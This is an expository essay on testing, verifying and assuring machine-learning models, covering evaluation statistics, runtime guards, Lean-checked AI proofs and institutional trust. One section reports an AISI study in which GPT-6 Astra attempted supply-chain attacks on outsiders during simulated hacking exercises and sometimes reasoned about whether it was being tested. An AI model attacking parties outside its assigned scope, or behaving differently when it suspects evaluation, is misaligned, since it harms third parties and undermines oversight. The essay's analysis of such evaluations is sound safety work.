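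Christakis and colleagues could still use the violations to guide training. They retrained the moon-landing model with extra practice from positions where it had violated a property. In eight of ten pairs of training runs, the best version with this extra practice had fewer violations than the best version without it. In the other two pairs, the numbers were equal.

Enişer's doctoral thesis, *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (2025), extends the approach to models that translate programs from one programming language to another. A program has many acceptable translations, so he checked 38 relations between translations instead of comparing each one with a single correct answer. For example, if a tester renames a parameter in the original function, the translated function should still have the same number of parameters. One could test a summarising model similarly, by changing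 a company's name throughout a report and checking that the new name appears in the summary. Each relation covers only a small part of what makes a translation or a summary good.

### Evaluations as samples

An evaluation is a planned set of tests that measures a capability or tendency of a model. Its items are usually a sample from a much larger range of questions that somebody could have asked, so the score is an estimate. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 items correctly. For a proportion p measured on n independent items, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

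SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.16/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the result is 80 percent, plus or minus about 2.5 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many items.

A second model that scores 82 percent on a different set of 1,000 items may be no better than the first, which scored 80 percent. The margin on the difference between the two scores is about 3.4 points, which is larger than the 2-point difference itself. Testing both models on the same items can show whether the second is better. If their results differ on only 60 items, of which the second model gets 40 right and the first 20, the difference is still 2 points, but the margin shrinks to about 1.5 because the 940 items on which the models agree no longer add noise.

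All these calculations assume that the items are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 1,000 items are ten questions on each of 100 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. For groups of m items whose results have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.5, the margin widens by a factor of about 2.3, from 2.5 to 5.8 points. If the model always got all ten questions on a passage right or all ten wrong, the test would contain only 100 independent results and the margin would be 7.8 points.

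Asking the same question repeatedly creates the same problem. A language model's output is usually partly random, so one model can get two different scores on the same test. Repeating each item reduces this noise, but ten answers to one question can't be counted as answers to ten separate questions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple once analysts allow for repeated items. *evalci* also notes that one model's scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

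The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has released a statistical tool that keeps an evaluation running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough. AISI has also found that raising the limit on how much computation a model may use changes its measured capability, so a score reported without that limit is incomplete, however many test items the testers used.

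Testers must also choose what to count. David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, warns in a column that different measures of performance can rank models differently. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a pedestrian. One detector misses 10 pedestrians and raises 90 false alarms, so its accuracy is 90 percent. Another misses 50 and raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 95 percent. Choosing by accuracy would select the detector that misses five times as many pedestrians, and testing on more images would not correct the mistake.

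The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which test cases were sampled. It doesn't show whether the test measures the quality it is named after, or whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

### Tests that look for failures

Random samples are a poor way to find unusual failures. Greer (2022), in *Rethinking Testing of Machine Learned Models*, argues that the focus on held-out test data discourages developers from looking for corner cases, the rare combinations of circumstances that break a system. She contrasts this with software engineering, where testers have deliberately stressed systems for decades.

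In adversarial testing, a person or a program searches for inputs that make the model fail, often using each attempt to choose the next. Suppose a detector fails on one street image in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 images would most likely contain no failures, whereas a good search might find 40 in 100 attempts. Developers could learn a lot from those 40 images, but the 40 percent reflects how effective the search was and is not an estimate of the failure rate on the road.

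A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the next searcher may succeed, as ChatGPT's first users did. Adversarial tests are suited to finding out whether anyone can make the model do something, while estimating how often it happens requires a sample from a range of situations that the testers have described. A sample large enough to estimate how often a common behaviour occurs may still be too small to put a useful upper limit on the frequency of a rare one.

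### What a finished characterisation looks like

A usable result includes a named behaviour, its rate, the conditions and the uncertainty. AISI's September 2026 comparison of several OpenAI models includes most of these. AISI designed it after AI agents in real cybersecurity tests had attacked outside organisations. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the models simulated hacking exercises with a defined target and looked for attacks on anyone else, such as the maintainers of open-source software that the target used.

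A language model wrote 100 scenarios in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be open by accident. The team ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. Other language models simulated all responses from computers and people, so no attack could reach a real system. The team also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, to measure the model's own behaviour.

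GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in an outside project in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 made no such attempt, though Souly and colleagues tested it on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while a model was still on the earlier steps of an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

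Each model had about 500 runs, five for each of 100 scenarios. If all the runs were independent, the margins of sampling error would be about 4 points for Astra and 2 for Sol. However, runs of the same scenario are related. On the most pessimistic assumption, that all five runs of a scenario always end the same way, the margins would be about 9 and 5 points. Even then the two intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the models.

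Test conditions affect the measured rate more than sampling error does. Souly and colleagues selected the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks in early testing. Astra carried out the attack in 26 of 50 runs on those scenarios, or 52 percent, which shows how much selecting difficult cases can raise a rate. They then added one sentence to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the count fell to 4 of 49. The full set of 100 scenarios was also far from a sample of ordinary use, because the instructions for writing it described what kinds of scenario were likely to provoke the behaviour.

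In OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, which seems to contradict AISI's result. Both findings can be true, because AISI studied one kind of violation under pressure and OpenAI reported on a wider range of tests. Nobody can say which model is "safer" without specifying the conditions, which is the main argument for conditional claims.

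Souly and colleagues consider simulation awareness the main limitation of their results, since Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real and may have acted differently as a result. In a later study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI left Astra's results out of one experiment for this reason.

GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in an outside project in about 29 percent of runs, give or take up to 9 points for sampling. The runs were simulated hacking exercises designed to provoke this behaviour, with OpenAI's classifiers off and at most 200 turns. A company deciding whether to let Astra work unsupervised could act on this finding by restricting internet access, keeping the classifiers on and stating the scope explicitly.

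Testers can also get the conditions wrong. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. But a configuration error had given the models access to internal systems from the start, so the result applies to an attacker who already has a foothold, rather than the outside attacker AISI had intended to simulate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that no security team was watching the network.

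### Credentials for a model

Shaw's idea of credentials offers a way to keep such findings together. She represents a credential as a set of entries with four parts each:

⟨attribute, value, credibility, provenance⟩

The attribute is a property that matters for the intended use. The value may be a number, a range or a judgement in words. Credibility is how much confidence the value deserves, and provenance is where it came from, such as a requirement, a proof or a measurement. Shaw's example is the response time of a program. One entry gives the requirement, at most 10 milliseconds 90 percent of the time. Others give a benchmark result of 8 ± 2 milliseconds with high credibility and an observed value of 9 ± 5 milliseconds with low credibility.

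A traditional specification would contain only the requirement. A credential can hold several estimates of the same property, even when they conflict, and a reader can compare each with what the application needs. For a company that is considering GPT-6 Astra as an unsupervised agent, part of the credential might look like this:

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on outsiders during assigned work | At most 1 run in 10,000 | Not applicable | The company's requirement (invented for this example) |
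| Attacks on outsiders in provocative simulations, classifiers off | 29% of runs, ± up to 9 points | Medium: the model may have noticed the simulation | Tests by Souly and colleagues |
| The same in the ten most provocative scenarios, with explicit scope | 4 of 49 runs | Low: few scenarios | Tests by Souly and colleagues |
| Violations of security and safety restrictions overall | Fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium: the developer tested its own product | Evaluations by OpenAI |
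| Attacks on outsiders in the company's own use, classifiers on | Unknown | None | The company has yet to measure it |

The credibility ratings are judgements, and another reader might rate OpenAI's tests higher or AISI's simulations lower. The table at least makes such disagreements visible. Unlike a single safety score, it also shows that no entry matches the requirement in the top row, because the measurements were taken under other conditions.

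Shaw doesn't claim that credentials can justify every use. She thinks that because language models are statistical, people can make only probabilistic claims about them, not give the hard assurances that safety engineering requires. Sufficient correctness works best where handling an occasional failure costs less than preventing it. She also warns that people tend to give successful products new responsibilities, so the confidence required rises over time. For example, a summarising tool that at first helps analysts may later supply text that nobody reads before a decision is made.

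Measurements go out of date as well. AISI tested particular versions of Astra and Sol, and retraining a model or changing its classifiers could alter the rates. Shaw wants the provenance entries to record which values depend on which others, so that the company can tell which measurements to repeat after such a change.

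## The case for checking outputs and guarding the system

A company that can't establish how often a model misbehaves in its own use can still limit the harm it does. GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in exercises where internet access seemed to be open. A firewall that allows connections only to a short list of addresses would stop any attack on other addresses, and engineers can verify a firewall because it has a specification. Advocates of this approach try to show that a simpler component is reliable, rather than the model itself. That component is either a guard that can override the model or a checker that tests each of its answers.

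### Dependability and trustworthiness

In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) contrast two perspectives on systems with learned components. The dependability perspective, which comes from traditional engineering of critical systems, requires the people who build and assess a system to understand almost completely how it works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with each one. They must set this out in an assurance case, a written argument backed by evidence. A large neural network can't meet that standard, because nobody can analyse its weights well enough and tests cover only a fraction of the possible inputs.

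In the trustworthiness perspective, developers can justify some confidence in a learned component itself by training, analysing, testing or restricting it in suitable ways. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both views and describe a spectrum between them, but they work near the dependability end. A car maker at the trustworthiness end might rely on its pedestrian detector because it missed few people in tests. At the dependability end, the car maker would assume that the detector sometimes misses people and try to show that the car is safe anyway.

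In a self-driving car, a perception system turns camera images into a model of the road, including lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and an action system uses that model to choose manoeuvres. Engineers can build a conventional guard that simulates each proposed manoeuvre and blocks the unsafe ones. But if the guard uses the same model of the road, its simulations contain the same mistakes. When the perception system misses a pedestrian, she is missing from the simulation too, and the guard approves a path that hits her. The engineers therefore have to assure the model of the road or give the guard a separate, simpler one.

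### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking takes the second approach. A simple sensor such as radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a conventional controller applies the brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the United States will require automatic emergency braking on new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029.

A simplified version shows why engineers can assure such a guard. A car that approaches a stationary object at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, needs a distance of

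d = v·t + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that is 6 + 56, or about 62 metres. The guard brakes when the gap shrinks to that distance. It doesn't need to classify the object.

On a wet road the deceleration might be only 4 metres per second squared, and the stopping distance grows to almost 119 metres. A guard set for dry roads would then brake too late, while one set for wet roads would interrupt many harmless manoeuvres in dry weather. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want each guard to cover a narrow operating domain, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles per hour, for which engineers can state and check the assumptions.

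They admit several drawbacks. The guard may brake when nothing is wrong, perhaps because the car has left the guard's domain or because the main system was already planning to steer around the object. It brakes hard where slowing slightly a little earlier would have been enough. It does nothing about other hazards, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision.

Better engineering can't remove all of the false alarms, for a reason that Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, make precise in a mathematical study of when an AI system may rely on a message. Let W be the set of situations that the designers consider possible, and obs(w) what the sensors report in situation w. A guard is sound if it accepts an observation o only when

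every w in W with obs(w) = o passes the safety checks.

Suppose a cardboard box and a concrete block return the same radar signal. Driving on is safe only for the box, so a sound guard must brake for both. Alglave and Cousot prove that a guard can accept exactly the safe cases only if situations that look the same always call for the same decision. To avoid braking for boxes, the engineers need a sensor that distinguishes them from blocks. The result also depends on W, the set of situations the designers supply, so the guard may fail in a situation they left out.

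A guard for a software agent can fail by relying on an out-of-date observation. In Alglave and Cousot's running example, an agent helps a woman renew her passport. It checks her draft application and records that the draft is ready. She then edits a required field, but the record of the successful check stays in the agent's context. A guard that requires only a successful check would let the agent submit the edited draft unchecked. The guard must also confirm that the check applies to the current version and that the agent has permission to submit it.

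### Layers of defence

Bloomfield and Rushby propose a safety system between the main system and the emergency braking system to make harsh interventions rarer. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system would eventually detect an obstruction and brake hard. The safety system could act earlier by treating the object as possibly dangerous and making the car change lanes.

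This middle layer uses machine learning, so it can't meet the dependability standard either. It doesn't have to, because the safety argument depends on the emergency brake, and the middle layer only has to reduce how often the car needs to use the brake. This works best if the two learned systems fail in different situations, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider plausible but hard to demonstrate for any particular design.

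A car could also carry several emergency systems, such as one for highways and one for city traffic, with a selector that turns off those that don't fit the situation. The selector would probably need machine learning to recognise the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task is simple enough for the weaker assurance of the trustworthiness perspective. But a selector that mistakes a city street for a highway would turn off the emergency system the car needs, so part of the safety argument again depends on a learned component.

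In the longer term, they hope to assure the car's main model of the road. Perception would use the current model to predict what the sensors should report next, instead of working from images to objects, and would correct the model when the prediction is wrong. A large error, such as when an obstacle suddenly appears, would trigger a slower and more careful process. They present this as a direction for research.

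### Guards for language models

The designers of a car know what it is for, so they can list its hazards and build a guard for each. The developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to plan medication. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore expect only weak guards for such a model, covering very general properties such as obeying the law.

Bloomfield and Rushby also claim that language models have no model of the world at all and are "therefore completely unpredictable", though they allow that implicit models may emerge in training. Other researchers dispute the claim. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on sequences of Othello moves and could read the position on the board from its internal activations.

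The case for guards holds even if a language model represents the world well. Bloomfield and Rushby want a guard even for a self-driving car, which has an explicit model of the road, because nobody can guarantee that the model is accurate. The same reasoning applies to a language model if nobody can inspect how it represents the world.

External checks are more useful when the model's output is formal. If a language model writes a program, a verifier can try to prove that the program meets a specification. When the proof fails, the verifier can sometimes produce a counterexample, which the language model uses to try again. The user relies on the verifier and can ignore how the model arrived at the program.

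### Checking the answer instead of the program

Computer scientists worked out the theory of this approach long before language models existed. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checking a program's answer each time it runs, a more modest aim than proving the program correct on every input.

Checking an answer can be far easier than producing it. A person factoring 8,051 by trial division tries the primes in order and succeeds at the twenty-third, 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication and a quick test that both numbers are prime. For suitably chosen numbers with many hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer, yet a laptop can multiply the factors almost instantly. The gap is smaller for sorting, but checking a sorted list still takes less work than sorting it.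 The checker goes through the output once to confirm the order, then counts how often each item occurs in the input and output to confirm that the two lists contain the same items. Both checks work equally well whether the answer came from a proven algorithm, a neural network or a lucky guess.

Some answers can't be checked so directly. Suppose a program compares two networks of points and lines and reports that they are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. That answer contains nothing to multiply or count, so Blum and Kannan's checker runs the program again on a new input. The checker secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its labels and runs the program to see whether it reports that the shuffled network matches the first one.

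If the networks really are different, a correct program always gives the answer that the checker expects. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue about which one the checker picked, so the program has a 50 percent chance of being caught in each round. After k rounds a wrong answer survives with a probability of at most

2⁻ᵏ

which is about one in a thousand for ten rounds. The guarantee covers this one answer and says nothing about the next.

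Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues apply the idea to learned models in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They train a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed verification program that the answer is right. One of their tasks is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, a model might answer 18. The verifier can easily confirm that 18 divides both numbers, but so does 9, and division alone doesn't show that 18 is the greatest. The model therefore also supplies two multipliers, 4 and −5:

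4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side, so it must divide 18. Therefore no common divisor can be larger than 18.

During training, the model either imitates exchanges that the verifier accepted or receives a reward when the verifier accepts one of the model's own exchanges. Tests can confirm that the trained model succeeds on most inputs, while the verifier's protection against wrong answers holds for every input and every model, including a malicious one. When the verifier rejects an answer, the user is left without one, so an application also needs a safe fallback.

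### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

The largest public trial of this approach is now in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

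Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of these versions, so a mathematician who accepts the kernel doesn't have to trust OpenAI or its model.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from the collection on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos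 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts.

Three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate, because specialists need much longer than a few weeks to read so much. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). By late November, Infobae was reporting further corrections of errors that had invalidated conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to turn out to be right or repairable, but he expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the more than half that had no Lean version.

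Lean's kernel catches sign errors that break an argument, so this episode supports the case for machine checking. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The company had come closer to that in August with ten results. It said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had helped formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

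Formalising takes work, even when the final check is quick. OpenAI said that finding its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, took 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying it took 17 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Lean also can't show that a result is new or important, or how anyone produced it. For example, no proof checker can confirm OpenAI's claim, reported in Dent (2026), *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

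### Someone must read the statement

A Lean proof can be valid and still prove something other than the theorem in the manuscript's title, so a person has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended mathematics.

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, bases a working method on this division of labour. Over five weeks, he used consumer subscriptions to direct a small group of AI agents, which produced more than 320,000 lines of Lean, a compiler and a chip design. No human reviewed any of the proofs. Under his Salt method, the agents return an implementation, a specification, a proof that the implementation meets the specification, tests, and certificates that restate the specification in simpler terms.

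The certificates exist to help the human reader. If S is the full formal specification and S′ the simpler restatement, the kernel checks that

S ⇒ S′

S′ can therefore omit part of what the agents proved, but can't add to it. In the sorting example, suppose S requires only that the output be in order, which a program that returns an empty list satisfies. A reader who asks for a certificate that the output has as many items as the input won't get one, because that property doesn't follow from S. This reveals the missing requirement, but only if the reader thinks to ask. For this reason, Hickey leaves it to people to state what they want and to read what the agents proved.

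His error log supports that choice. Over two weeks in July, the kernel and the agents' checks on one another caught about 250 errors, including claims with the wrong scope, outdated citations and faults in formal statements. No incorrect proof entered the record, but the kernel makes that impossible by design. According to Hickey, the errors occur mainly in the statements and designs, and no kernel can check whether those match what people want.

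Hickey concludes that AI has made verification economical, and his project is better evidence for this than a forecast would be, but the evidence is one specialist's account of his own work. He spent more than 37 hours on the project during a closely measured period of almost five days. He calculated a ratio for the cost of verification, then withdrew it the same day because a second run changed it by a factor of 52. The hardware is also only partly verified. In the first chip design he submitted, about a third of the storage elements came from designs that the kernel had checked, and agents had written ordinary hardware code for the rest.

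### Outputs that have no cheap checker

A short procedure can settle whether factors, divisors and formal proofs are right, but most useful outputs can't be checked this way. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, distinguishes confirming a proposed answer from confirming that the model has missed nothing. If a model gives 0 and 1 as the solutions to x³ − x = 0, substitution confirms both but doesn't reveal that −1 is missing. Algebra can show whether any solutions are missing, because a cubic equation has at most three roots and a symbolic solver can find them all.

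Diagnosis has no such method. A doctor can check that pneumonia fits a patient's symptoms and X-ray, but no procedure can check for everything else that might be wrong. Yin argues that checks on open-ended questions like this can at best compare an answer with independent evidence, such as a laboratory result, and can't show that the answer is complete. A second language model is a poor substitute for that evidence because it may make the same mistakes as the first.

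Advice is even harder to check. Someone who asks whether to accept a job in another city may still not know years later whether the answer was good, because she never sees how the alternative would have turned out. A program can check a summary's length and the names in it, but not whether it includes what the reader needed.

Guards have the same limit. A hospital could put a simple, well-tested guard around a model that recommends treatment, to block every prescription above the maximum dose. If the diagnosis was wrong, the guard would still let through a prescription for the wrong drug if the dose was within the maximum.

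## The case for relying on institutions

Patients can't check most of their doctors' diagnoses. They rely on doctors because medical schools examine them, licensing bodies can bar them from practice, and courts can make them pay for negligence. People rely on drugs, aircraft and ordinary software in much the same way, although all of these sometimes fail and hardly any come with a proof. Advocates of institutional trust want a similar arrangement for learned models. Organisations would examine a system, answer for the harm it causes and have the power to withdraw it.

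Computer scientists were arguing about this long before learned models were common, because people already trusted programs that nobody had proved correct.

### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that even mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process rather than by following a formal derivation from axioms. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, circulates a draft if they find it plausible, and submits it to a journal. Readers restate the result in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work, and confidence grows because many people have had a reason to look for a mistake.

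The process is slow and fallible. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Later, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find an error in the other's proof. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group had reached the American result by a different method.

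De Millo and colleagues thought that formal proofs about programs could never go through this process. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof, which nobody would read or use again. Real specifications are also long and change constantly. The payroll of the French national railway, for instance, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. They urged programmers to aim for reliability as engineers understand it, which never means perfection. Programmers had used the numerical algorithm Reverse Cuthill-McKee for years, because it did better than its predecessor in tests and in production, before mathematicians proved that it was superior.

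De Millo and colleagues also predicted that no automatic verifier would ever report success on a real-life program, but the verification of seL4, an operating-system core, has since proved them wrong. Small proof checkers have weakened the claim that people must read a proof before they can trust it, since no human reviewed the proofs in Hickey's chip project. But De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that requirements start out informal, so the step from a requirement to a formal specification must be informal too, and this is still true even when Lean has checked the proof.

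A reply to *Letter to the Editor* in the same journal acknowledges that the paper made some excellent observations but argues that it offered a false choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and the most naive advocates of verification. Engineers can combine proof with other evidence, as the developers of seL4 do.

### Proofs about physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more radical objection in *Program verification* (1988). An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove theorems about it. A program running on a computer causes physical events, and Fetzer argued that deduction can't guarantee what a physical thing will do. He concluded that verification could not fully guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

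Fetzer also rejected the social account of proof. Barwise writes in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that Fetzer thought De Millo and colleagues had confused formal proofs with the sketches that mathematicians publish. In Fetzer's view, the social process only determines which sketches correspond to a genuine proof.

Three of Fetzer's critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, replied that his reasoning would make physical science impossible too, because physicists also use mathematics to predict what real objects will do. Barwise agreed that a proof is about a mathematical model and that people need separate evidence that the model fits the machine. He thought models of computers fit unusually well, because people designed the machines and know how they work.

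Paulson (2025), a verification researcher, takes a similar view in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. He thinks Fetzer's argument defeats only those who believe that proof makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 developers still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it doesn't cover, and the system's speed. They even test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended. Somebody has to decide which assumptions need testing and when the tests are good enough, so a proof reduces the need for human judgement but doesn't remove it.

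### How software became reliable without proof

Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, once called programming an exact science in which deduction could reveal everything a program would do. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he tried to explain why software worked so well when hardly anyone had proved any of it correct. He cites MacKenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on computers, which attributed only about ten to software errors, mostly wrong radiation doses for cancer patients. He also points to telephone exchanges, which ran on tens of millions of lines of code that programmers changed thousands of times a year.

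Hoare gives much of the credit to management. Designers had to defend their work before experienced colleagues at every stage, from the first plan to the test results. If the reviewers weren't satisfied, the designers reworked the design and presented it again. These reviews made designers prepare reasons for their decisions and helped managers learn of delays early.

Hoare's account of testing answers Dijkstra's point that tests can't show the absence of bugs. When a factory finds a defective product, good managers inspect the production line and may close it until they find the cause. He argues that a software test should likewise examine the methods and skills that produced the program. If testers design severe tests in advance and the program passes them all the first time, its programmers probably work well. He recommends preparing more tests than anyone has time to run and choosing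 among them at random at the last minute, so that programmers can't adapt the program to the tests they expect.

Programmers also simply fixed the errors that they or their customers found. This shouldn't work well if a large program contains a vast number of errors, and Hoare explains its success by comparing bugs with two kinds of mosquito. One kind bites at once, so people soon find it and swat it, while the other hardly ever bites. Most customers use a program in stereotyped ways, so early use exposes most of the errors that would trouble them. Suppose customers of a mature system still find 100 errors a year, each so rare that it would cause trouble only once in 5,000 years. The system then contains roughly

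100 × 5,000 = 500,000

such errors. Fixing 100 a year would take 1,000 years to remove a fifth of them, yet the system works well enough for its users.

Over-engineering limited the damage from the errors that remained. Programmers added checks that should never have been needed and made systems restart quickly after a failure. In some systems, programs called software audits searched the central tables for implausible entries and reset them to safe values, which extended the time between crashes from hours to months. Customers of a telephone exchange didn't notice the occasional lost entry, but Hoare warns that the same technique could cause a plane crash if used in air traffic control.

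Hoare presents reliable software as partly a success of research on proof, even though few programmers wrote proofs. The research gave programmers reasons to avoid jumps from one part of a program to another, and to declare what type of value each variable may hold so that a compiler can check its use.

Two later essays with the same title qualify Hoare's account. *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020) objects that he mentions human operators only as a source of error, although they also keep such systems running. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Regehr finds that full proofs remain outside mainstream practice, while automated tools that catch shallow errors are common. He is less satisfied with security, where companies release software and patch it after somebody finds a hole, and he knows of no better solution than formally verifying security properties.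 The mosquito argument fails for security because attackers search for errors that ordinary users would never encounter.

Developers of learned models can adopt some of these practices. They can plan severe tests in advance, treat a failed test as evidence about their training methods, and restore an earlier version after a failure. But reviewers can't read weights the way they read code, and retraining a model to correct one mistake may change its behaviour elsewhere. People also use a general-purpose model in far more varied ways than they use a telephone exchange, so early use probably exposes a smaller share of its errors.

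### Trust without explanations

Hoare's customers chose their software, but most people are subject to AI rather than users of it, as Knowles and Richards (2021) point out in *The Sanction of Authority*. A loan applicant may never learn that a bank used a model to assess her, and she can't avoid such models by switching banks if every bank uses one. Even an expert couldn't examine all the models that affect her life.

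Knowles and Richards reject the common assumption that people will trust AI once somebody explains how each model works. They draw on sociologists who argue that people in large societies trust strangers by relying on safeguards and penalties that apply to everyone in a given role. A patient who meets a new doctor in a hospital doesn't investigate the doctor's career, because she assumes the hospital and the medical authorities have done so.

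They take three requirements for such trust from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. A bank's lending model can illustrate them:

- There must be accepted rules, such as a ban on discrimination, and visible penalties for breaking them.
- People need shared signs of compliance, such as an agreed statistical test for discrimination.
- Somebody must have the power to enforce the rules, for example by ordering the bank to stop using the model.

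Knowles and Richards found many published principles for ethical AI but little to enforce them. They want developers to document their models in a standard form for expert auditors outside the company. They also want a collection of past decisions about particular models, like case law, so that auditors treat similar systems alike.

They also claim that explaining the inner workings of AI to the public could even reduce trust, because it suggests that people must judge each model for themselves. Auditors would still need explanations, but everyone else would need to know only that someone with the necessary skills and authority had examined the model. Members of the public could still take a developer to court.

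A system is trustworthy if it deserves people's reliance, whereas trust is their willingness to rely on it. People may distrust a safe aircraft or trust a useless remedy. Knowles and Richards argue that organisations become more trustworthy when they have to earn trust. That is plausible where the public can see failures. Otherwise a company could win trust with a certificate from an undemanding auditor. They count certification as a good sign only if it rests on a genuine audit, but the public they describe cannot tell whether it does. Their paper also presents a theoretical model, without measurements showing that visible regulation raises trust or that explanations lower it.

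### What each mechanism adds

How well institutions perform is an empirical question, but the purpose of each of their mechanisms is fairly clear.

**Separation of duties** gives a task and the check on it to different people, so that one person's mistake or dishonesty isn't enough to cause a failure. Accountants prepare a company's figures and auditors verify them. Similarly, a car maker could keep the test images for a pedestrian detector away from the team that trains it, so that the team couldn't tune the detector to the test, even by accident.

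Independent reviewers gain nothing from approving a system. Two departments of one company can have separate duties and still share an interest in releasing the product on time. Knowles and Richards consider internal ethics boards useful but insufficient for public trust because these boards are part of the company. However, outside reviewers know less about the system and depend on the documents and access that the developer gives them.

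**Staged approval** limits how many people an undiscovered fault can harm. The car maker might test the car on a closed track, then with trained safety drivers in one city, before selling it. Each stage would provide evidence that the previous one couldn't, and at each stage the reviewers could refuse to let the car maker continue.

Incident reports cover far more use than any test programme does. One collision at dusk may look like bad luck to the company involved, but twenty similar reports from different cities reveal a pattern. The reports are most useful when testers use them to change later tests. Hoare describes how programmers who maintain large systems rerun a set of tests after every round of changes, including tests that caught earlier bugs, because changes often bring old errors back.

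**Liability** gives a company a reason to look for faults before its customers find them. Hoare observes that error rates in industry fall dramatically when the people who cause errors have to pay for them. Lawsuits can also establish what counts as acceptable behaviour. But Knowles and Richards note that people are less likely to sue over discrimination by a model because the discrimination is hard to detect. Liability is also a weaker incentive if the possible damage is much larger than the company could pay.

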